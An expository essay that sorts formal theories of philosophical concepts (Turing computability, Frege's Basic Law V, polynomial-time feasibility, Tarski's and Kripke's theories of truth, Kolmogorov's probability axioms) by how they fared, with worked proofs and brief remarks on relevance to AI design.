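# How formal theories of philosophical concepts have fared, and what this means for AI design

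## What is a formal theory of a philosophical concept, and what counts as success?

A formal theory of a philosophical concept describes the concept in axioms, definitions or equations exact enough that people can prove what follows from them. Philosophers and mathematicians have produced such theories in earnest since the late nineteenth century. Gottlob Frege attempted one for classes and numbers, Alfred Tarski for truth, Andrey Kolmogorov for probability, Alan Turing for computation, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for rational choice, and Kenneth Arrow for collective choice. Formal theories of knowledge and causation came later. Students now learn some of these theories as established fact, but Frege's collapsed nine years after its first volume came out.

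This record matters to AI designers because they can build such a theory into a system's design or training target, so that the system acts on it, including any errors in it, without treating it as open to revision. The risk of doing so depends partly on how often such theories succeed, and estimating that requires a definition of success.

### Explication and its critics

Giving a formal theory of a philosophical concept is usually called explication, a term from Rudolf Carnap, who used it in the 1940s and explained it most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which also presents his own theory of probability. An explication replaces a vague concept with an exact one that is meant to serve the same useful purposes. Carnap judged explications by four criteria, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes and applies to rival definitions of intelligence.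 The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one, though "close similarity is not required". It should be exact, with rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it supports many general statements (empirical laws if the concept is empirical, theorems if it is logical). And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

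Carnap's example was the word "fish". In older usage it covered almost anything that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis, that excludes mammals. Piscis matches the older usage less closely, but zoologists adopted it because the animals it covers have much more in common, which supports many more generalizations.

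Carnap held that because the old concept is vague, it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is more satisfactory than another. That makes it hard to count successes and failures. His view seems correct about borderline cases but too lenient about the rest, because an exact theory can fail objectively, either by contradicting itself or by entailing something that no user of the concept will accept.

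P. F. Strawson made a more basic complaint in an essay for a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy. He argued that someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand how it works in ordinary talk, so offering an exact substitute changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that a special tool works better for a particular job.

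The reply works when the puzzle came from trying to do something with the concept, such as proving a theorem or measuring a quantity, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know what people mean by it. Strawson's objection is strongest when someone asks a question in the old vocabulary and gets an answer in the new one, and nobody checks that the two still match in that case.

### Analysing, replacing, modelling

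Part of that quarrel comes from confusing three aims. A theorist may want to analyse the ordinary concept by stating exactly when competent speakers apply it. A single clear counterexample (a case where the theory conflicts with a judgement we are unwilling to give up) refutes an analysis. A theorist may instead want to replace the concept, as the zoologists did, in which case a conflict with ordinary usage, such as over whales, is no objection. Or a theorist may want to model part of the concept, as physicists model motion without friction, knowing that the model fails elsewhere and hoping to know where.

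Whether a formal theory succeeds depends on whether it is meant as an analysis, a replacement or a model, as the logician's "if" shows. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true, so "if Paris is in Spain, then snow is green" is true. This fails badly as an analysis of the English "if", but the same formula has served as a replacement for "if" in mathematical proofs for over a century. As a model, it captures one feature of ordinary conditionals, that a true A with a false B refutes them, and ignores the rest.

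Even a good formal theory can be too loose or too tight. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2019) takes this distinction from knowledge engineering, the branch of AI that writes human knowledge down in logic. A theory is too loose if it admits interpretations that nobody intended. For example, a theory about pets might include the sentence "Nemo lives in the bucket". Unless an axiom rules it out, Nemo can be a fish and the bucket a cage with no water in it. A theory is too tight if it excludes situations that its author meant to allow. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller regard looseness as normal in formal theories and tightness as the more serious fault, because a theory that is too tight lets us draw conclusions that do not follow from the concept.

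Defenders of a theory sometimes present it as an analysis and then, when someone finds a counterexample, say they only ever meant it as a model. The remedy is to judge each theory by its original purpose.

### Five outcomes

On that basis the histories of formal theories sort into five outcomes.

| Outcome | What became of the theory | Evidence that puts it there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held | Specialists still accept it for its original purpose, with its core unchanged | Decades of use and attack without a counterexample that stuck |
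| Bounded | It survives, but fails to cover part of what its authors meant it to cover | A proof, or an agreed case, that lies beyond its reach |
| Revised | Its authors or successors changed the core definition to meet counterexamples | An old and a new version that disagree about the same case |
| Split | Several incompatible theories of the concept stay in use, each keeping part of the original idea | Informed specialists who go on choosing different theories |
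| Overturned | Its supporters gave it up | A contradiction, or a plainly wrong answer |

"Split" describes a concept and the other four labels describe a theory, so a concept can be split while each rival theory of it holds for a narrower job. An impossibility theorem (a proof that no theory can meet every condition on a list, though each looks reasonable) often causes a split, because different people drop different conditions. People will argue most about the border between held and bounded, since every theory leaves something out. The test is whether a theory's authors meant it to cover what it leaves out.

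### The best case: computability

In the 1930s logicians needed a precise definition of a mechanical procedure. David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide, for any statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Someone could present such a procedure without defining the term, but proving that none exists requires a definition.

Turing's 1936 paper started from a person calculating with pencil and paper by fixed rules, and stripped away whatever made no difference to the result. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, retrace the steps:

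1. The shape of the paper does not matter, so a tape of squares, as long as needed, can stand in for it.
2. The person uses finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart, and strings of symbols do the same work anyway.
3. The person takes in only a bounded number of squares at a glance, and moves attention only a bounded distance at a time.
4. The person has finitely many relevant states of mind, since a written note can replace any extra one.
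5. The current state and the symbols in view fix the next action.

This leaves a finite table that gives, for each state and each symbol read, the symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and the next state. Such a table defines a Turing machine. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that every procedure a person could follow mechanically has such a table.

Alonzo Church had based a different definition on the λ-calculus, a notation in which every expression stands for a function and the basic step is to substitute an argument into a function. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, had defined a class of functions by systems of equations from which one can derive each value by substitution. Within a few years Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that all three definitions cover exactly the same functions.

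The proofs work by simulation. A Turing machine can carry out each step in the λ-calculus or in Gödel's equations, because each step is a mechanical rewriting of symbols. In the other direction, a single number can encode a Turing machine's entire condition (tape, position, state). Church's and Gödel's systems can both define the simple arithmetic that turns one code into the next, and repeating that step reproduces the machine's whole run.

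This kind of convergence is persuasive because there are many ways to guess wrong, so three wrong guesses from different starting points would be unlikely to land on the same class of functions. All three could still be wrong in the same way, though, and Ladha and colleagues rank convergence well below Turing's direct argument. They also explain why the convergence was no accident. If a person with pencil and paper can follow a system's rules from a description of them, then Turing's analysis applies to that person, so a Turing machine can simulate the system. Any more powerful system, such as a machine that completes infinitely many steps in finite time, must therefore have rules that a person cannot follow this way.

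Gödel's change of mind supports the ranking. When Church first proposed to identify mechanical calculation with the λ-calculus, Gödel found the idea unsatisfactory. Kleene then proved that the λ-calculus agreed with Gödel's own definition, but Gödel accepted the identification only after Turing's analysis.

The definition was useful immediately, since Church and Turing each used an exact notion of procedure to prove that the procedure Hilbert wanted does not exist. Nobody has had to change the definition since, so the theory has held. It was originally meant to capture what a person can calculate by following rules, and what physical machines can do is a separate question. Robin Gandy, Turing's former student, argued in 1980 that discrete machines can calculate no more than a person can, given that a bounded region holds only a limited amount of information and that signals travel at finite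 speed.

### The worst case: Frege's classes

Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone, and for that needed numbers to be logical objects of some kind. Frege chose classes. The principle that governs them, Basic Law V of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), looks like a truism. Write ext(F) for the class of things to which the concept F applies. Then:

ext(F) = ext(G) if and only if F and G apply to exactly the same things.

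In Frege's logic, every concept has such a class, and classes are themselves objects to which concepts may or may not apply. In June 1902, while the second volume was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a problem.

1. Let R be the concept "is the class of some concept that does not apply to it". So R(x) means that for some concept F, x = ext(F) and F does not apply to x. Let r = ext(R).
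2. Suppose R applies to r. Then some F has r = ext(F) and does not apply to r. But ext(F) and ext(R) are the same class, so by Law V F and R apply to the same things, and R does not apply to r. The supposition refutes itself.
3. So R does not apply to r. But then r is the class of a concept, namely R, that does not apply to it. By definition, R applies to r.

In Frege's logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, so the whole system failed. Frege added a hurried repair to the second volume, but Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that the repaired law also yields a contradiction if at least two objects exist.

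Two replacements appeared in 1908. Russell's theory of types sorts objects and classes into levels, so nobody can state that a class does or does not belong to itself. Ernst Zermelo's axioms, which became the standard foundation of mathematics after additions by Abraham Fraenkel and others, drop the assumption that every concept has a class. They let a mathematician collect the things that satisfy a condition only from within an existing set A. Russell's construction then gives the set r of all members of A that are not members of themselves, and the old argument proves only that r is not in A. Since A was arbitrary, no set contains everything. In the 1980s, logicians noticed that Frege's arithmetic needs only a weaker principle than the law, that two concepts have the same number when their instances pair off one to one, and that this principle is consistent if ordinary arithmetic and analysis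 are.

Before Russell's letter, Law V would have scored well on all four of Carnap's criteria. It was close to the ordinary idea of a class, perfectly exact, simple, and fruitful enough to yield arithmetic. The criteria presuppose consistency. Still, the law's exactness made the mistake possible to find. The informal idea of a class contained the same contradiction, and people had reasoned with that idea for a long time without noticing the problem.

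### In between: feasible computation

Much of what a Turing machine can do in principle would take longer than the age of the universe. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately suggested counting a problem as feasible if some algorithm solves every input of length n within a number of steps bounded by a polynomial, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, n² is ten thousand, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved within a polynomial bound, and the claim that P captures feasible computation is called the Cobham-Edmonds thesis.

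The case for P is good. The class stays the same across reasonable types of computer. For example, a machine with several tapes can recognise palindromes in about n steps, while a machine with one tape needs about n², but both are polynomial. A narrower limit such as n² would be exceeded as soon as a programmer ran one n² procedure inside another. One objection is that n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial too. Ladha and colleagues reply that once somebody finds a polynomial algorithm for a problem people care about, the exponent almost never stays high. They concede that this is a tendency in research and doesn't prove anything.

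Different definitions of P show some convergence. Cobham also defined the polynomial-time functions without mentioning machines, by limiting how functions may call themselves, but he had to include a starting function that supplies polynomial growth. In 1992, Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook gave a definition that doesn't need this function. It lets a program use the result of a recursion as data but not to control how long a further recursion runs, and the functions that remain are exactly the polynomial-time ones. This result is probably the best evidence that P is more than a convenient cutoff.

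P lacks an argument like Turing's. Ladha and colleagues try to supply one by repeating his 1936 analysis for a person with only a feasible amount of paper and time. Every step still holds, and the result is a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the argument doesn't show that this limit is a polynomial. Turing needed only the sharp distinction between finite and infinite, whereas "feasible" has no sharp boundary and specialists draw the line in different places. In property testing, for example, where algorithms sample a small part of their input, even reading the whole input counts as too slow.

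They go further and argue that no such argument can succeed at present. If the person may toss a coin and make occasional errors, the same reasoning leads to BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every input. Nobody knows whether BPP is larger than P. They say that an argument precise enough to show that feasible computation must be P would have to settle that question, which philosophical reflection is unlikely to do.

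This last step looks too strong. One could say that P captures feasible computation without coin flips and BPP captures feasible computation with them, and leave open whether P equals BPP. The argument does show that the everyday idea of feasibility doesn't settle whether coin flips are allowed. But it also depends on open problems staying open, and several were resolved in 2026. In October OpenAI released a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with very little memory, one of the results that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed in *Open No More* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. No such proof has appeared for polynomial-time algorithms.

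Later that month, another OpenAI result exposed a weakness in using any growth rate to measure feasibility. The exponential time hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a formula, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes fewer steps than this, so the hypothesis is false. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

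That algorithm is still far slower than polynomial, so it does not place its problem in P, but a polynomial algorithm could have the same defect. Fortnow allows for this in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). P could turn out to equal NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, through an algorithm too slow ever to run. P and NP could also turn out to differ while existing software goes on solving the cases people care about. Polynomial time therefore counts as bounded. Its definition has not changed since 1965 and complexity theorists use it daily, but a problem in P can be impractical to solve, and a problem outside P can be routinely solved.

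## Can truth be defined exactly?

Truth looks easier to define than feasible computation, because nearly everyone accepts the same starting point: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski turned this remark into a test. A definition of truth for a language should entail, for every sentence A of that language,

"A" is true if and only if A.

This pattern is the T-schema, and each instance of it is a T-sentence. The schema isn't a definition, because each T-sentence covers only one sentence and a language has infinitely many sentences. We also can't just write "for every A, 'A' is true if and only if A", because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* points out, the A inside the quotation marks is only a letter of the alphabet. Tarski wanted one finite definition that entails all the T-sentences and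 doesn't rely on notions like "means" or "refers to".

### Tarski's definition on a small language

Tarski first defined satisfaction, a relation between a formula and an assignment of objects to its variables, and then used it to define truth. He needed this step because the truth of a long sentence can't always be worked out from the truth of its parts, some of which are neither true nor false. For example, "x is a city" has no truth value until we decide what x stands for.

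Take a language about three things: London, Manchester and the Thames. Let City(x) mean that x is a city, and Larger(x, y) that x is a larger city than y. The clauses are:

- An assignment satisfies City(x) if it gives x a city, and Larger(x, y) if it gives x a larger city than it gives y.
- It satisfies "not F" if it does not satisfy F.
- It satisfies "F and G" if it satisfies both.
- It satisfies "for some x, F" if we can turn it into an assignment that satisfies F by changing at most what it gives x.
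- A sentence, meaning a formula with no variable left open, is true if every assignment satisfies it.

Now take the sentence "for some x, City(x) and not (for some y, Larger(y, x))".

1. Only assignments that give y London and x Manchester satisfy Larger(y, x).
2. So an assignment satisfies "for some y, Larger(y, x)" exactly when it gives x Manchester.
3. It satisfies the negation when it gives x London or the Thames.
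4. It satisfies City(x) when it gives x London or Manchester, so it satisfies both halves only when it gives x London.
5. We can change any assignment so that it gives x London. Every assignment therefore satisfies the whole sentence, which is true.

The clauses turned a question about truth into the question of whether some city has no larger city, which is the condition on the right-hand side of the T-sentence.

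The clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, which is not yet a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* gives the standard repair. We count any relation between assignments and formulas as a satisfaction relation if it obeys all the clauses. We then prove that exactly one exists, and define "a satisfies F" as "some satisfaction relation holds between a and F". This definition quantifies over relations, so we have to state it in a language with some set theory in it. Tarski called the language under study the object language and the richer one the metalanguage.

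### From the liar to a theorem

The need for a richer language comes from a puzzle usually credited to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. By the T-schema, L is true if and only if L is not true.
2. Suppose L is true. Then by step 1 it is not true, so the supposition refutes itself.
3. So L is not true. Then by step 1 it is true, which is a contradiction.

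Arithmetic alone can produce L, so banning phrases like "this sentence" would not help. Every formula of arithmetic can be given a code number. Suppose that some arithmetical formula True(x) applies to exactly the codes of the true sentences.

1. Let D(x) be the formula "putting the numeral for x into formula number x gives a sentence that is not true". Arithmetic can express this, since substitution is a mechanical operation on symbols and we have supposed that True(x) is available.
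2. D(x) has a code number too. Let it be d, and let L be D(d).
3. L is about the sentence we get by putting the numeral for d into formula number d. That sentence is L. So L holds if and only if True does not apply to L's code.
4. By supposition, True applies to L's code if and only if L is true. So L is true if and only if it is not, and no such formula as True(x) exists.

By Tarski's undefinability theorem, no language can define truth for all its own sentences if it has classical logic (each sentence is true or false, and none is both) and can express elementary arithmetic. Adding a new truth predicate doesn't get around this. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a set of lecture notes, shows that whichever set E of sentences the new predicate applies to, the liar sentence L ("L is not true") is true exactly when L is not in E, so E is never the set of true sentences. A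 language can still define truth for its sentences below a fixed level of complexity, but no single definition covers all the levels.

### Levels of language, or gaps

The contradiction follows from three assumptions: the language contains its own truth predicate, every T-sentence holds, and the logic is classical. Tarski gave up the first. In his approach, a base language has no truth predicate, a second language contains "true" for sentences of the first, a third contains "true" for sentences of the second, and so on without end. This keeps classical logic and every T-sentence at its proper level, but English has a single word "true" rather than one for each level.

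Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, objected that speakers cannot assign the levels in Tarski's hierarchy. Suppose John Dean, Richard Nixon's former counsel, says that nothing Nixon says about Watergate is true, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's statement, but the hierarchy allows at most one of them to do so, because a statement can only attribute truth or falsity to statements at lower levels. Yet we can often tell who is right. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's statement is false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, Dean's statement is true.

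Kripke also showed that we can't identify paradoxical sentences by their form alone. "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" is an ordinary remark. But suppose it is the only thing Jones says about Watergate, and Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, both remarks are paradoxical, possibly without either speaker knowing it.

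Kripke's own theory keeps a single truth predicate and lets it be undefined for some sentences. It handles these gaps with rules from Stephen Kleene. "Not A" is undefined when A is. "A or B" is true if either part is true, even when the other is undefined. An "every" sentence is true if all its instances are true, false if at least one is false, and otherwise undefined. At stage 0, the truth predicate is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, it is true of the sentences that came out true at the stage before and false of those that came out false.

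Let Dean make only the first and third statements below, and Nixon only the second.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dean: "Burglars entered the Watergate" | true | true | true | true |
| Nixon: "Nothing Dean says is true" | undefined | false | false | false |
| Dean: "Nothing Nixon says is true" | undefined | undefined | true | true |
| K: "K is true" | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
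| L: "L is not true" | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

At stage 1 the truth predicate applies to the remark about burglars, which makes Nixon's statement false. At stage 2 it does not apply to Nixon's statement, so Dean's second statement is true. The facts about who said what determine the levels here, whereas Tarski had to assign them in advance.

Once a sentence gets a value, it keeps it. In a rich language, sentences continue to get values through infinitely many stages, but the supply of sentences is limited, so the process eventually stops at what Kripke called a fixed point. There, A and "A is true" are both true, both false or both undefined. If we start by stipulating that K is true, we reach another fixed point where K is true, and likewise if we stipulate that it is false. L has no value at any fixed point, and Kripke defined paradoxical sentences as those for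 which this holds.

The theory has two main drawbacks. The smaller one is that some harmless generalizations, including "every true sentence is true", are undefined because some of their instances are about sentences like L. Kripke offered another rule for gaps that makes all laws of logic true, but under it "L or not L" is true although neither half is. The larger drawback is that nobody can assert in the language itself that L is not true. L is not true at any stage, but the sentence "L is not true" is undefined. We have to use a metalanguage to say it, and Kripke conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained. He did not recommend one fixed point or one rule for gaps over the others.

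### Axioms instead of a definition

Logicians can also leave truth undefined and write down axioms for it, usually on top of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Two axioms look hard to do without:

- Negation: "not A" is true if and only if A is not true.
- Iteration: "A is true" is true if and only if A is true.

Negation and Iteration contradict each other. L is the negation of "L is true". By Negation, L is true if and only if "L is true" is not true. By Iteration, "L is true" is not true if and only if L is not true. So L is true if and only if L is not true.

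The theory FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987, keeps Negation but replaces Iteration with two rules. If A is a theorem, we may infer that A is true, and if "A is true" is a theorem, we may infer A. The logic is classical. An "and" sentence is true exactly when both its parts are true, and corresponding principles hold for "or", "every" and "some". But Vann McGee had proved in 1985 that any theory of roughly this kind has a strange defect. It appears in the sequence G, "G is true", "'G is true' is true", and so on, where G is the sentence "some member of this sequence is not true".

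1. Suppose G fails. Then every member of the sequence is true, including G itself.
2. Each member after G attributes truth to the one before it. All these attributions are true, so by the axiom for "every", the generalization "every member is true" is true as well.
3. That generalization amounts to "not G". So "not G" is true, and by Negation G is not true, which contradicts step 1.
4. So G is a theorem. By the rule, "G is true" is a theorem, then "'G is true' is true", and so on through the sequence.

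In FS we can therefore prove of each member that it is true, and also prove that some member is not true. Logicians call this omega-inconsistency. It isn't an outright contradiction, because no finite proof can combine infinitely many cases, but FS cannot be a correct account of truth if its numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its purely arithmetical theorems are still all correct. In *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, Stern (2017) derived the omega-inconsistency from Löb's theorem, a result about provability.

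The other well-known theory, KF (for Kripke and Solomon Feferman), keeps Iteration and drops Negation. Its axioms follow Kripke's rules. For example, "not (A and B)" is true if and only if "not A" is true or "not B" is. In KF we can recover far more of Tarski's levels than in FS, which yields only the finite ones. The drawback is that KF's own logic is classical, but the notion of truth it describes is not. In KF we can prove that L and its negation are either both true or both not true. If we add an axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, we can prove that L is not true. Since L is the sentence "L is not true", we have then proved L and also proved that it is not true.

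Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten removed the mismatch in 2006 by using Kripke's logic throughout, but the resulting theory proves much less, even about arithmetic. *The Power of Naive Truth* argues that this weakness is avoidable, because a different non-classical theory can recover a large part of classical analysis.

### Keeping only the harmless T-sentences

A simpler idea is to keep the T-schema and delete just the instances that cause trouble. The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested this in 1990, and McGee showed in 1992 why it fails. Take any sentence B. The method that produced L also produces a sentence C equivalent to "C is true if and only if B". Its T-sentence is

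C is true if and only if C.

If we replace the last C with its equivalent, the line becomes "C is true if and only if (C is true if and only if B)". This holds exactly when B does, whether or not C is true. So a T-sentence that looks trivial can be equivalent to any sentence B.

Let B be an arithmetical sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. The T-sentence that amounts to B is consistent with PA, and so is the one that amounts to "not B", but we can't keep both. McGee proved that there are uncountably many maximal consistent sets of T-sentences, meaning consistent sets that would become inconsistent if we added any other T-sentence. So "keep all the harmless ones" doesn't pick out a single theory, and many of these sets entail false statements of arithmetic. According to *Maximally Consistent Sets of Instances of Naive Comprehension* (2017), McGee also showed that, given minimal assumptions,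 no mechanical procedure can list axioms for any of them.

Halbach proved in 2009 that a cruder filter works. If we keep only the T-sentences for sentences in which "true" always appears under an even number of negations, no false arithmetical statements follow. This filter also discards many harmless T-sentences.

### Does truth have any content of its own?

Deflationists hold that "true" is only a device for endorsing many sentences at once, as in "everything she said is true", and that it explains nothing. In the 1990s Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland proposed an exact version of this view, on which axioms for truth should be conservative, meaning that adding them to a theory should not let us prove anything new that doesn't mention truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005, revised 2025) surveys the results for Peano arithmetic.

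T-sentences for purely arithmetical sentences are conservative but too weak to prove generalizations such as "a conjunction is true if both its parts are". Tarski's clauses, taken as axioms, give these generalizations directly and are also conservative. By PA's induction principle, whatever holds of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every number. If we also allow this principle for statements about truth, we can argue that the axioms of PA are true and that each step of a proof preserves truth. It follows, by induction on the length of the proof, that every theorem of PA is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it is not a theorem, so PA is consistent. Kurt Gödel had proved that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

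Hartry Field replied for the deflationists in 1999 that the extra strength comes from induction, which is a principle about numbers, not truth. *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło, 2021) made that reply harder to sustain. It added to Tarski's clauses only the principle that if a disjunction of any finite length is true, then one of its disjuncts is true. This is enough to prove PA consistent without assuming induction for truth. Adding only the converse principle, that a disjunction is true if one of its disjuncts is, yields no new theorems of arithmetic.

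What we can prove by adding principles about truth also depends on the theory we start from. Over PA, adding to Tarski's clauses the principle that whatever follows logically from truths is true lets us prove that PA is consistent. Enayat (2026) explains in *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* that the same principle is conservative over ZF, Zermelo and Fraenkel's axioms for sets, meaning that it lets us prove nothing new about sets. If we instead add only the claim that all axioms of ZF are true, the result is also conservative. Adding both lets us prove that every theorem of ZF is true, and therefore that ZF is consistent.

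These results refute a version of deflationism that its critics formulated, as Wcisło and Łełyk (2017) acknowledge in *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate*. A deflationist may reject that version. But it is harder to still claim that truth is a mere device while accepting everything we ordinarily believe about it, since some of those beliefs have arithmetical consequences.

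### A gap that lasted 26 years

In 1986 Henryk Kotlarski published an argument that bounded induction, which is induction for statements that concern only numbers below some limit, is enough for the consistency proof. He reasoned that every theorem of PA is true because all the logical axioms are true and the single rule of inference preserves truth.

With only that one rule, however, the logical axioms must include tautologies with any number of "for every" phrases in front. Bounded induction is enough to prove that the tautologies themselves are true. But the obvious proof that they stay true with c such phrases in front, for arbitrary c, uses induction on a statement about all numbers, which bounded induction does not cover. Richard Heck and Albert Visser independently noticed this gap around 2012. Wcisło and Łełyk report that at least three papers cited the result, that some repeated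 the faulty proof, and that some were written after the gap was known.

For a while nobody knew whether Kotlarski's claim was true. Wcisło and Łełyk proved part of it in 2017, after a referee caught a substantial mistake in their first version. Łełyk's doctoral thesis supplied the rest, according to *Local collection scheme and end-extensions of models of compositional truth* (2020), and the full proof appeared in a journal in 2023. The claim was true and only its original proof was faulty, whereas Russell's letter to Frege had exposed a false axiom. Still, the faulty step had been in print for 26 years, in a field whose readers check proofs professionally.

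### What held and what split

None of this has undermined Tarski's definition of truth for a language that doesn't contain its own truth predicate. In 1956 he and Robert Vaught published the version now in use, which defines truth in a structure. For example, "x + y = y + x for every x and y" is true of the whole numbers but false of some other structures with an operation written "+". Model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures satisfy which sentences, rests on this definition, and Enayat still opens with the same clauses as the textbook account.

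Around 1970, computer scientists adapted Tarski's method to define exactly what programs do. They replaced the assignment of objects to variables with the state of a computer's memory, and defined the meaning of a command as a function from the state before it runs to the state after. The meaning of "do A, then B" is the function for A followed by the function for B. The meaning of a loop is a smallest fixed point, built in stages much as Kripke built his.

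Tarski's definition has therefore held. He meant it for formalized languages and doubted that anyone could define truth coherently for everyday speech, so the liar paradox shows a limit he had already stated. Specialists have not settled on one theory of truth for languages that can talk about themselves. Friedman and Sheard listed twelve plausible principles about truth and found nine ways to keep as many as possible without contradiction. Kripke's fixed points, KF, FS and several non-classical theories are all still in use. Scharp (2020), in *Conceptual engineering for truth*, concludes that the ordinary principles for truth are inconsistent and looks to new concepts to replace the concept of truth.

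## Do the axioms of probability say what to believe?

Tarski's definition of truth specifies what has to be the case for "snow is white" to be true, but not whether snow is white. Probability theory has a similar gap, because someone can calculate flawlessly from starting probabilities that everyone else finds absurd. Showing that the calculus is right therefore would not show that it determines which probabilities to hold.

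### The calculus

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933. Take a set of possible outcomes, such as the six faces of a die, and let an event be any set of outcomes. A probability function P gives each event a number such that:

- P(A) is never negative.
- The event that contains every outcome has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

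The probability of A given B is P(A and B) / P(B), if P(B) is not zero. With a fair die, the probability of a two given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

Mathematicians argue about these axioms mainly in cases involving infinity. For infinite collections of events, Kolmogorov strengthened the third axiom to countable additivity: if no two events in a sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of all their probabilities. This rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Some ticket is certain to win, so the tickets' probabilities should add up to 1. But if each ticket has probability zero, the sum is zero, and if each has the same positive probability, the sum is infinite. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti saw nothing incoherent in such a lottery and accepted only the finite version of the axiom. According to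 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002, revised 2023), Kolmogorov himself regarded infinite probability spaces as idealized models and said that his restriction to countably additive ones was arbitrary.

The other dispute is about conditioning on events of probability zero. A point chosen at random on a globe has probability zero of lying exactly on the Greenwich meridian, so the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. But we can still ask how likely the point is to be within 30 degrees of the equator if it lies on that line. One approach is to replace the line with a thin region and let it narrow. The answer is 1/2 if the region is the slice between two neighbouring meridians, which is widest at the equator, and 1/3 if it is a strip of constant width. Kolmogorov concluded that such a probability makes sense only relative to a way of dividing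 up the alternatives. Others, including Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, took conditional probability as basic and wrote axioms for it.

Neither dispute has displaced Kolmogorov's axioms from mathematics, which is what he wrote them for, so the theory has held.

### Why should beliefs obey it?

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and de Finetti soon afterwards, argued that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the axioms. They measured a degree of belief by the price at which someone would buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the belief is true. Suppose Ann believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60p for a bet on each. The two bets cost her £1.20 and exactly one pays, so she loses 20p whether or not it rains. If both degrees were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy both bets from her for 80p and collect £1.

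A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. People are open to one if and only if their degrees of belief break the three axioms. The argument's weak point is its link between belief and betting. Ann could refuse to bet, or quote different prices for buying and selling, as people often do when the odds are unknown, as in Ellsberg's paradox. The argument also supports countable additivity only if people can make infinitely many bets at once. Someone who gives each ticket in the infinite lottery probability zero would sell a £1 bet on every ticket for nothing, and would be certain to owe £1.

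The accuracy argument doesn't rely on bets. Suppose Ann believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. Her error is the sum of the squared distances between her degrees of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Whether or not it rains, her error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If she lowered both degrees to 0.5, it would be 0.50 in either case. For any degrees of belief that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth however things turn out. Degrees that already obey the axioms have no such alternative.

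This argument depends on squaring the distances. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win, and we measure error by plain distance. Believing in each horse to degree 1/3 gives a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while believing in each to degree zero gives a total error of 1, whichever horse wins. Defenders reply that plain distance is a bad measure, because a person who believes in each horse to degree 1/3 would expect to reduce their error by switching to zero.

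In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the probability calculus from weaker assumptions. He assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers, and that our belief in "not A" depends only on our belief in A. He also assumed that our belief in "A and B" depends only on our belief in A and our belief in B given A. In probability theory, the first of these is the product of the other two. Cox concluded that if the functions relating these beliefs are smooth enough, any such degrees of belief can be rescaled into probabilities. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called this the strongest argument for using probability theory.

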